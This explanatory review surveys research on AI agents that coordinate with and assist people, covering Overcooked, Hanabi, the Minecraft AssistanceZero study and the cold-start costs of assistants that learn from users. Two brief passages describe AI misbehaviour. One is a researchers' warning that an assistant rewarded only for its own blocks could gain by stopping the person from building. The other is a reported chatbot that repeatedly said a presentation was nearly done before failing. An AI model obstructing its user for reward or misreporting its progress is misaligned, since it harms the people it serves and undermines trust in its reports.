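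People still rated the new agents better than the E3T agents on qualities such as adaptability and how frustrating they were. The difference was significant for a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen (*p* < .01). The new agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that making way for people and adapting to a person who is playing badly both lower the score somewhat.

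The advantage was greatest in unfamiliar places. In 100 new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored nothing with partners from separate training runs. This is a serious weakness for agents such as household robots, which can't train in every home beforehand.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, varied an agent's practice partners in another way. They penalised the partners for approaching certain situations in the game, such as standing in a particular spot, so the partners had to find another way to do the job. The main agent practised with these partners and with copies of itself, without knowing what the partners were avoiding. In a study with 40 people, it scored higher than six other kinds of agent in all five standard kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth cooperation.

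This is the strongest result so far for Overcooked without human data, but none of the other agents had trained with a model that imitates people. The rankings also vary between studies. When Kang and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, Fictitious Co-Play beat Cross-Environment Cooperation in three of the four kitchens they reported in detail, while Jha and colleagues had found that Cross-Environment Cooperation did better on average. The rankings probably depend a lot on how researchers implement and tune each other's methods.

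### Why a later study favoured human data

In 2021, Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent trained with a model that imitates people. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They tested agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new, harder version where players can make onion or tomato soup and a partner who adds the wrong ingredient can ruin the dish.

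They also developed a method for creating new partners from recorded games played by people or simulated agents. One neural network summarises a player's style in a recorded game as 16 numbers. Another predicts the player's next action from these numbers and the player's actions so far. Choosing new numbers produces a partner with a new style, perhaps somewhere between those of two recorded players. The agent practises with a different partner in each game. If a few human games are available, the researchers can adjust the networks to fit them and choose numbers close to the human average.

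The table shows average scores with people. The "varied population" is a group of simulated partners rewarded during training for behaving differently from each other.

| What the agent practised with | Human data | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play partners | No | 26 | 34 |
| New partners modelled on these | No | 58 | 65 |
| Varied population | No | 76 | 64 |
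| New partners modelled on this population | No | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of people | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| New partners modelled on people | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| New partners modelled on the varied population and people | Yes | 91 | 93 |

The clone-trained agent scored more than twice as high as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in both kitchens. Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal:

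- **Human data.** Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of this data to train the clone that their agent practised with. Liang and colleagues drew on a set of 15 games of the same length for Counter Circuit, and recorded 38 shorter games in the new kitchen.
- **Simulated partners.** Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents to serve as partners, and Liang and colleagues trained eight. In the 2021 simulations, going from 32 to eight lowered the number of deliveries from 10.6 to 9.1.
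- **Training time.** The Fictitious Co-Play agent trained for a billion steps in 2021 but only 100 million in 2024.
- **Difficulty.** The 2021 result is an average over five kitchens, some of them easy. Liang and colleagues used only complex ones, where a small group of partners is more likely to miss something that people do.

Neither study varied all of these separately, so their relative importance is unclear. The first three suggest that the 2021 comparison favored Fictitious Co-Play and that the 2024 one put it at a disadvantage.

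The fourth is more fundamental, because a group of simulated partners can miss an entire strategy. Liang and colleagues tried another population method, CoMeDi, which looks for partners with different conventions but avoids combinations that sabotage the game. Since mixing the two recipes ruins the soup, CoMeDi never produced partners who used tomatoes. Its agent scored 57 in Counter Circuit but only 27 in the new kitchen. Modelling new partners on this population raised the second score to just 35, because the population contained no examples of cooking with tomatoes, which a few recordings of people would have provided.

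Even so, human data did not always give better results. In Counter Circuit, the agent that practised with the varied population easily outscored the clone-trained agent. In the two-soup kitchen, an agent without human data scored 88 and the clone-trained agent 85, a difference well within the margin of error. Combining simulated and human data gave the highest score in both kitchens, although in the two-soup kitchen the improvement over the clone-trained agent was not significant (*p* = .43).

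### The Hanabi challenge

Researchers have often tested Hanabi agents with their own private models of human players, which makes results hard to compare. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a common test in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players share a large collection of conventions. They trained models to imitate these players, then improved the models through self-play, with a KL penalty that kept them close to human play. This produced four models, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game.

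The extra training made the models much more reliable. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with themselves, and the improved models did so in 0.1% or less. The improved models still played like people. In two-player games they had never seen, they chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones. They gave hints about as often as people do. But the researchers had not yet tested them in games with people.

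Entrants can't download the human models. They get 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games to train on, and then play 1,000 games against the models over the internet. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero. The table gives the average scores that Dizdarević and colleagues published when they launched the challenge.

| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
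| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Trained against a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a KL penalty | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | Pretraining and a written guide | 9.91 | 14.62 |
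| DeepSeek-R1 | Pretraining | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Trained against a clone (outside the challenge's limits) | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, beat every agent that used only the 1,858 released games. The agent trained against a clone beat it only with the full dataset of 101,096 games. The full-data agent may have had an advantage, since it practised with a clone of the same players that the test partners imitate. Its lead of 1.55 points could be smaller with people who use other conventions.

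Fictitious Co-Play did poorly at Hanabi, although it practised with four saved versions of each of 36 agents. This fits the warning from Strouse and colleagues about complex games. Hanabi has so many possible conventions that 36 training runs can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Human data looks more valuable in the three-player game. The full dataset raised the score of the agent trained against a clone by almost seven points, and no agent without human data scored nearly as high. But the researchers had no trained three-player version of off-belief learning, so the best data-free method is missing from this comparison.

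The challenge also measures how well agents predict people's moves, using a loss that is lower for better predictions. In the two-player game, the simple clone had the lowest loss of the agents within the limits, at 0.86, but the worst score. Off-belief learning had a loss of 1.33, and the agent trained against a clone came second despite a loss of 10.82. An agent can therefore be a good partner while playing quite differently from people. It can also predict people quite well and be a very poor partner, probably because a few mistakes take it into situations that its data doesn't cover.

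DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. Giving the model a written description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score but made little difference with three players. In the two-player game its median score was zero, so at least half of its games ended in failure. It played only 100 games in each test instead of 1,000, so its averages are uncertain by roughly a point, and its narrow lead over the improved clone in the three-player game could easily be due to chance.

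These scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now. In 2026, Chirra and colleagues used newer models to help train Hanabi agents, which did better with human-like bots than the best earlier agents did.

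## Which works better in a direct test, imitation or assistance-game training?

Agents that play Overcooked or Hanabi know the goal from the start and only have to learn how to work with their partners. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two kinds of training in a Minecraft game where the assistant also has to find out what its partner is building. With imitation, the assistant learns to copy recorded play, in stages modelled on how a chatbot is trained. With assistance-game training, it practises the game with a simulated person. Assistance-game training worked much better, both in simulation and with people, but the assistants trained by imitation had far less pretraining than a chatbot has.

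### The houses and the score

The plans come from an earlier project whose participants could build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled many of the houses down to fit within 9 by 8 by 8 blocks. Both players have unlimited blocks, so the assistant can't help just by fetching materials, which makes its job harder.

The score depends on the distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current building $s$ into the plan $\theta$. At each step, both players receive the amount by which this distance has fallen:

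$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $s'$ is the building after both have acted. If the person places a correct block while the assistant places a wrong one, the distance doesn't change and both score zero.

### Why an ordinary algorithm learned to do almost nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't.

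An untrained assistant acts more or less at random, so most of the blocks it places are wrong. If one in ten is right, each block loses 0.8 points on average, while standing still loses nothing. Early training therefore most clearly favors not building, and an assistant that stops building gets little evidence about when building would be worthwhile.

The rewards are also very noisy. The assistant shares its score with the person, so it may gain a point for something the person did. Even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point, and a game can last 1,500 steps, so it is hard to tell which actions mattered. PPO has to use this one signal to learn both what the person is building and how to help.

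Laidlaw and colleagues then made the problem easier for PPO, but this helped little. The table shows the results when the simulated person imitates human players. "Actions" here and below means blocks placed or broken.

| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Actions by the simulated person | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
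| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Also rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Also trained to pick the right type of block | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it places makes the reward signal clearer, but then the assistant and the person no longer share a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could get more reward by preventing the person from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

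They also tried training the PPO assistant to predict the plan, but the best version didn't include this training. Learning to predict the plan is apparently not enough if the assistant has no good way to use the prediction.

### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules for what each move does and who has won. The assistant has rules for how blocks behave, but not for what the person will do next or which blocks belong in the house. Its network fills these gaps with four predictions based on everything that has happened in the game so far.

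| What the network predicts | How the search uses it | What the network learns it from |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are good for the assistant | To decide what to try first | The actions that earlier searches favoured |
| How many points are still to come | To judge a situation without looking further ahead | The points that the pair went on to score |
| Which type of block belongs in each location | To estimate the reward for an action | The actual plan |
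| What the person will do next | To work out the next situation | What the simulated person did |

The actual plan is available for training because the researchers chose it, but the assistant never sees it during a game.

Before each action, the assistant runs a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. It picks one of its own actions to try.
2. It draws an action for the person at random, using the predicted probabilities, and works out what the building would look like.
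3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it considers possible.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, where the network predicts how many points are still to come.
5. It uses the total to update its estimate for each action it tried along the way.

In the first step, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

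Here $h$ is the history of the game, $Q$ is the average result of trying $a$ so far, $\pi$ is the probability that the network gives to $a$, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the search tries $a$, so the search also explores promising actions that it has rarely tried. The assistant repeats the whole procedure 100 times per action in training and 20 times in tests, and favours the action it tried most often.

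As in the earlier choice between acting and waiting, placing a block gains points on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. During the search, the network revises its prediction of the plan after each imagined action by the person, so the search can account for how the person's next move will reveal more about the house.

The assistant trained for about eight million steps. A version without memory gave no help. The network tended to predict the houses it had seen most recently. When the researchers added a KL penalty on changes to its earlier predictions, the share built by the assistant rose from 18% to 25%, though each figure is uncertain by about five percentage points.

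The search mattered only during training. When tested without it, an assistant that used just the network's first prediction built 27.3% of the house, so the network had learned to choose the actions that a search would select. AssistanceZero therefore didn't beat PPO by doing more computation during the game.

### Eight simulated people

The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with for millions of steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two learned to build a plan they could see through reinforcement learning alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones, trained to imitate five people in 18 recorded games. In half of these games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan. The last three used piKL, the method from Diplomacy that searches for higher reward while staying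 close to a clone's behaviour.

A lower prediction loss in the table means that the model gave higher probabilities to what people did when building alone. The last column comes from a separate test, in which each model served as the training partner for a different assistant. Every assistant then helped the same simulated person, the piKL model based on all the games. That simulated person needed 250 actions without an assistant.

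| Human model | Prediction loss | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | Actions needed with the assistant it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% | 230 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 215 |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 13% | 58% | 208 |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 18% | 71% | 204 |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 71% | 204 |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 40% | 82% | 192 |
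| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 42% | 92% | 187 |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 91% | 183 |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% | – |

The two reward-only models predicted people's actions badly. The PPO model's loss of 12.23 means it typically gave a person's next action a probability of about one in 200,000, compared with 15% for the best clone. Both reward-only models also finished in five minutes what took people more than 20.

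The clones, by contrast, predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes accumulated and led them into situations that the recordings didn't cover. The piKL models predicted slightly less well but worked at about the same speed as people. The speeds match partly because the researchers tuned the model. When they let it depart further from the clone, it finished 60% of the house in five minutes, and when they kept it closer, it finished 36%.

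The piKL-trained assistant has an advantage in the last column because it trained with the test partner. But it also did well with the all-games clone, which needed 159 actions with its help and 166 with help from the assistant trained with that clone. With only 100 games per pairing, this difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the piKL-trained assistant merely learned one partner's quirks.

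The assistant in the AlphaZero row had never practised with a model of real people. It still saved the piKL person 35 actions, but it saved the all-games clone only eight out of 200. Data about how people behave therefore made the assistant much more reliable, though some of its ability to help came from knowing about houses and the game.

The piKL models plan as if the assistant will do nothing, so unlike the human in the paperclip example, they don't deliberately teach it. The assistant still learned to treat a single broken block as a correction to the whole row.

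### Imitation against practice

For the comparison with imitation, the researchers modeled their method on how developers train language models. The best clone played 10,000 games with the plan visible. The researchers then deleted the plan from the records and trained a new network to predict the clone's actions. This "pretrained" assistant works much like the autocomplete in a code editor. When it is confident, it continues what the person seems to be doing. Otherwise, it mostly avoids interfering.

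They then fine-tuned this network to copy the experienced player who had acted as the assistant in half of the recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of training settings, so the weak result below isn't due to a lack of tuning. The best combination started from the pretrained network rather than random weights, although it discarded the part that chooses actions.

Each assistant then helped the piKL person build houses from the test set:

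| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Actions by the simulated person | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Assistance-game training saved the simulated person 66 actions, or 27%, bringing the total down to 179, while imitation saved only four or five. The total of 179 is uncertain by about 11 actions, which is far too little to change the ranking.

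This is partly because the clone could see the plan, so many of its choices depended on information that the pretrained assistant lacked. Predicting the person is also a limited way to help. An assistant that correctly predicts the person's next block can save them one action, but a better helper might finish the roof while the person works on the walls. The fine-tuned assistant had examples of real help to copy, but from only nine games.

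The human study had 16 participants, each with a different house from the test set. They built it once alone for practice, then four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human player. The order varied so that each condition came first, second, third and fourth equally often, because people get faster as they learn a house. The participants didn't know which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed. Laidlaw and colleagues explain on the project's website that none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the houses before.

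| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (*p* < .05, one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, and said the fine-tuned assistant was not helpful at all. Sixteen people are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but the difference in ratings between the two AI assistants is large and consistent with the simulation results.

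### How strong were the imitators?

This result is good evidence that practice in an assistance game can beat imitation of a small amount of data. It is much weaker evidence about current assistants, whose pretraining uses vast amounts of text. The "pretrained" assistant learned from a clone of five people, and the clone's 10,000 games contain no more information about human behaviour than the 18 games used to train the clone. The clone also built poorly, and the assistant copied its mistakes.

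Better data for imitation existed. *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset* introduced records of the order in which people built 2,500 Minecraft houses, and used them to train a program that completes a half-built house in a human-like way. An assistant pretrained on these records would have learned from real builders instead of from a program that imitates people. More recordings of expert helpers might have been even more useful, because participants rated the human expert above AssistanceZero, and an assistant that copied the expert perfectly would have been rated above it too.

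RLHF is also missing from the comparison, so the experiment can't show that assistance games are better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise RLHF for rewarding single replies, which discourages a chatbot from asking what the user means. They say they left it out because RLHF usually has people compare single responses, and more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements. Nobody can easily judge whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. They add that supervised fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF. These reasons are understandable, but raters could perhaps have compared short clips of play instead.

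The winning assistant needed the assistance game, a training signal that taught it to predict the plan, and a search that used its predictions. The game alone doesn't explain its success, because the first PPO assistant played the same game for the same reward and was no more useful than the assistants trained by imitation.

### What the winner already knew

The AssistanceZero assistant didn't strictly learn from scratch either. Before it met a participant, it had practised on a set of houses designed by people, with a partner based on recordings of people. Its search also used the rules of the game. It only had to learn from its user which house to build. Its weights didn't change during play, so it kept what it learned about the house in its memory of the game.

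To see how much knowledge of houses could contribute, suppose an assistant has none, so that each of 400 locations is equally likely to hold any of the ten types of block, whatever the others hold. Picking out one of the $10^{400}$ equally likely plans takes about 1,329 bits, or answers to evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. This entropy limits an assistant's mistakes in Fern and Tadepalli's result. When the person places a block, the assistant learns the type at that location, worth 3.3 bits, but nothing about the other 399. Any block it adds elsewhere has a one-in-ten chance of being right and loses 0.8 points on average, so however well the assistant reasons, it can't help with a location until the person has already placed the block there.

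Real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so seeing one block makes its neighbours easier to predict. Suppose an assistant has learned these patterns. Given the blocks it has already seen, it can name the next one with probability 0.9, and it considers the other nine types equally likely. The uncertainty at each location falls from 3.3 bits to about 0.8, and the total from 1,329 to about 314. Adding the most likely block now gains 0.8 points on average. In this example, more than three quarters of the information about the plan comes from the prior and the rest from the person.

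The real proportion is unknown, because nobody has measured how predictable these houses are. But the example shows why the huge number of possible goals is a misleading measure of what the assistant learns from its user. It also suggests an assistant trained on houses would do much worse if its user wanted a bridge or a random sculpture. The tests used new houses from the same collection, so they don't show how well it would handle those other goals.

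### Would a language model do better?

This test left out the obvious competitor, a language model, which could have an advantage because it already has some knowledge of houses and people. The closest evidence comes from a small pilot study with a different task. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had people and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each partner saw only a flat picture of the target from their own side, and the finished structure had to match both pictures.

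In one version, the small language model GPT-5.4 nano controlled the robot. It predicted what the person would do under each of four possible goals, compared these predictions with the person's actual actions, and updated its estimate of the goal. A separate program rejected physically impossible moves. A second version left out the reasoning about the person's goal, and a third used a policy trained by reinforcement learning in self-play.

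Five graduate students worked with the full version, the version without reasoning about goals, and the self-play policy. They finished in an average of 5.2 steps with the full version and 6.4 without the reasoning about goals. Only one finished with the self-play policy, and the other four gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps. In simulation, two self-play policies working together had completed the task every time, in an average of five steps, while two language models succeeded in only six of ten attempts. Failing with people after doing well in self-play is a known problem for agents that have practised only with each other.

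The study supports pretraining over self-play, but it doesn't show how a language model would compare with AssistanceZero. The self-play policy never practised with a human model and couldn't use anything people said, while the language model could hold a conversation. There were also only four possible goals, which the robot knew in advance.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A language model would play an assistance game in which the actions are chat messages and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass. Some of the tests could be hidden from the simulated user, so the assistant would gain by fixing errors that the user would never notice.

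Researchers tried several similar ideas in 2026. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* withholds parts of a task description so that the assistant learns to ask about them, then tests it with real users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, small language models practised conversations with simulated users, and every version met more of the requirements in a standard test than the model it started from. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trains assistants that differ only in which simulated user they practised with, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their eight human models. In these projects, pretraining supplies the assistant's starting knowledge, and practice with a simulated user teaches it to find out what someone wants.

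## What does an initially unhelpful assistant cost?

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, trained in an assistance game, was useful from the first house a person built with it because it had already made its worst mistakes with a simulated partner. It had practised for about eight million steps, or more than 5,300 houses at 1,500 steps each. This practice used computing power, but with a real person it would have taken nearly 1,800 hours of that person's time, since people took roughly 20 minutes to build a house.

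An assistant that learns mainly from its user has a cold start, a period when it knows too little about its task or user to be useful. The user bears most of the burden of this period.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent teaching | Rephrasing a command, rating a suggestion | The user |
| Wrong actions to undo | Breaking a misplaced block, deleting bad code | The user |
| Harm from trying things out | A robot drops a cup, a program overwrites a file | The user, and sometimes other people |
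| Leaving too early | The user gives up before the assistant improves | The user, who loses the later help, and the developer, who loses a customer |

Undoing an assistant's mistake can take a person longer than doing the job alone. In a review collected in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025), a user complains that a coding assistant "Messed so much with my code". Some early mistakes are hard to avoid, because an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they help.

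Practice in simulation moves these burdens from the user to the developer only if the simulated person behaves enough like the real one. Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting assistants, for example, had practised only with a program and sometimes misread real people.

### A break-even example

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a mature assistant saves its user 66 actions per session, as the Minecraft assistant did in simulation, while a new one costs the user 40 extra actions. The new assistant is then 106 actions worse than the mature one. If each session closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the net saving in session $t$ is

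$$66 - 106 \times 0.8^{\,t-1}$$

| Session | Net saving | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | −40 |
| 2 | −19 | −59 |
| 3 | −2 | −61 |
| 4 | 12 | −49 |
| 5 | 23 | −26 |
| 6 | 31 | 5 |

The user loses about 61 actions in total over the first three sessions. The assistant first helps in session four, but the user doesn't break even until session six. The user would break even sooner if the assistant started out better or learned faster, and much later if it learned more slowly.

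| Assistant | First session that helps | Largest total loss | User breaks even in session |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 61 | 6 |
| Costs 20 actions at first instead of 40 | 3 | 23 | 4 |
| Closes 40% of the gap per session instead of 20% | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| Closes only 10% of the gap per session | 6 | 104 | 12 |

Halving the initial slowdown and doubling the learning rate both let the user break even in session four, but halving the slowdown keeps the largest loss much smaller. This matters because a user in session two doesn't know how later sessions will go. The assistant has slowed them down twice, and they can't yet tell whether it will ever become useful.

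Suppose a third of the remaining users quit after each session in which they lose more than they gain. Only 30% of the original users reach session four. Their gains don't make up for everyone's losses until session nine, and the 70% who quit recover nothing.

### Teaching a computer to understand commands

In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) measured how much work it takes to teach a computer that starts with no language. In their game, coloured blocks stand in a row of stacks, and only the player sees the goal arrangement. The player types a command in any language. The computer shows a ranked list of possible results, and the player scrolls down to the one they meant. Choosing it moves the blocks and gives the computer an example to learn from.

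The computer could already add or remove blocks in its small world, pick out stacks by colour or position, and combine these operations. It only did not know which words went with which actions, and the researchers reset the computer for every new player.

In the experiment, 100 people received three dollars each to complete 50 building tasks. The players typed 10,223 commands and accepted a result for 8,874 of them, or about 89 per player. A game took around an hour. Twenty-two players never taught the computer a real language. They typed random letters or phrases such as "how are you" and scrolled to find the right result, averaging 21.6 scrolls per command, compared with 7.4 for everyone else.

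Among the others, the most successful players consistently used a small, fixed vocabulary and needed about three scrolls per command. One player left out the spaces and typed commands like "orangeonorangerightmost", which the computer treated as a single new word, and needed 14. Others confused it by describing the finished arrangement instead of an action. Many players also learned during that hour and adapted their commands. For example, one began with "Remove the red ones" and later typed "Remove red".

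Wang and colleagues also ran the recorded games through different versions of the program and measured how often, on average, the top result was the one the player wanted. These averages cover the whole game, including the first commands, before the program had learned anything.

| Version of the program | Ten best players | All 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises whole commands | 25.4% | 17.6% |
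| Learns from parts of commands and actions | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Also assumes a cooperative speaker | 52.8% | 33.8% |

The assumption in the last row corrects a typical beginner's mistake. In an example from the paper, the computer has learned what "remove red" means, and the player then types "remove cyan". So far "remove" has gone only with removing red blocks, so the second version gives that action a probability of 0.6 and removing cyan blocks only 0.2. The third version models which of the two commands a cooperative player would choose for each action. It estimates that a player would type "remove cyan" with probability 0.43 to remove red blocks and 0.67 to remove cyan blocks. This lowers the probability of red to 0.24 and raises that of cyan to 0.38.

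Almost all the benefit went to the ten best players. Judging from the averages, accuracy for the other 90 rose only from 31.6% to 31.7%, and Wang and colleagues note that the assumption can even hurt players who are imprecise and inconsistent. So prior knowledge of how people communicate sped up learning only for users who communicated that way.

A current language model would understand "remove red" on the first try, which would save most players most of the hour. The five players who invented their own languages would probably still have to do some teaching.

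### Two assistants that trained on their users

In 2025 Gensyn, which is building a network for training AI models on many people's computers, released two free assistants that learned from the people using them. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that appears in the game "with only basic knowledge of the game's commands". It follows the design of AssistanceZero but retrains on a recording of its user after each session. The user therefore has to spend time on training that Laidlaw and colleagues did in simulation.

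The second assistant helped people solve short programming puzzles, and most of the programming knowledge it needed came from pretraining. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a frozen language model, Qwen2.5, that wrote the suggestions and a much smaller model that learned when to step in and what kind of help to give. Users taught the smaller model by keeping the lines they liked and deleting the rest. This took little extra effort, since people have to delete bad lines anyway, but a deletion is ambiguous. Someone practising for an exam might delete a correct line because they wanted to write it themselves.

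Gensyn warned users that the assistant might at first be "a bit clumsy or overeager", like an inexperienced junior developer. It asked them to be patient and said that the first few sessions would only establish a baseline. Gensyn didn't report in its announcements how many sessions either assistant needed before it saved its user any work.

Gensyn later discontinued both, as its *BlockAssist (Paused)* and *CodeAssist (Paused)* record. The company said it was concentrating on Delphi, a set of tools for creating information markets, before launching its main network. This change of business focus doesn't show that the method failed.

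### Do users leave?

People rely less on a tool after seeing it fail, though the effect can be modest. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, its use would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a much larger drop than the one in their bids. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce reliance significantly more than errors on hard ones.

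Early errors may matter more than later ones, which would be bad for an assistant that makes most of its mistakes at the start. But *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found no significant effect of timing when people had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions.

Some users keep using a chatbot after serious failures. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One, a business owner, had asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. Participants who felt AI had made them more capable generally didn't use it less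 after errors.

This is weak evidence about new assistants, because Beacock and colleagues recruited people who were already daily users. The study therefore missed anyone who had given up after a bad first week. The business owner could also weigh one failure against a long record of good experiences, which a user in the first three sessions of the break-even example does not have.

Data on who keeps using a tool are more relevant to the question. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft engineers who tried a new coding agent, Copilot CLI, and counted them as retained if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their code editor had 49% to 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than other engineers, but 12% to 15% lower odds of being retained. Murphy-Hill and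 colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar alternative to fall back on. The study can't establish the cause, and Copilot CLI was a capable pretrained agent from the first day. An assistant that slowed people down at first would probably lose more users to a familiar alternative. After five sessions with the assistant in the example, a user would still be 26 actions behind.

Early experience may also shape how people use an assistant they don't abandon. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that users settle into habits quickly. Those who explored more at the start were much more likely to keep coming back. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone who learns in the first week that an assistant can't do a certain job may never ask again, and so never discover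 that it has improved.

Users who leave a model may still come back, however. *State of AI* (2026), which uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports that most users of a given model soon drop it. Those who stay tend to have built their work around the first model that solved their problem. But in several groups of people who had tried models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, activity rose again after two or three months.

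### The cold start of a pretrained assistant

Pretraining shortens the cold start but doesn't remove it. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, an assistant that watches a user's screen and offers help without being asked. Coco runs on a pretrained model that can recognise what someone is doing on a computer, but it has to learn when a particular user wants to be interrupted.

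Ten people used Coco for a week in their everyday work. On the first day, six of them got no helpful suggestion at all. The researchers measured progress with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of suggestions the user welcomed, $FP$ the number they rejected, and $FN$ the number of times they had to ask for help because Coco had not offered any. For example, four welcome suggestions, six rejected ones and two requests give a score of 0.5. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week, and all six users who had received no helpful suggestions at the start later received some that they rated as helpful.

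One of the researchers also used Coco for a week and looked at what it had learned. By day two it had picked up crude cues for offering help, such as a "TODO" on the screen. By day five it offered help only when the user was filling in the "TODO", not when they were just scrolling past.

There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the users. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days, some with personalisation and some without. Several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Coco's users may likewise have become better at judging its suggestions, or more tolerant of them. The score also leaves out the times when someone wanted help but did not ask.

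In a larger test with four simulated users, one of the models that Shao and colleagues tried hardly ever offered help before adapting. Learning from feedback raised its F1 score from 0.04 to 0.52 for a user who wanted as much automation as possible, and from 0.14 to 0.81 for another who was eager for help. The scores for the two more reserved users barely changed. The model's false-alarm rate also rose from 5% to 25%, so users who want little help may get more unwanted offers and little benefit.

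### Starting from other people's preferences

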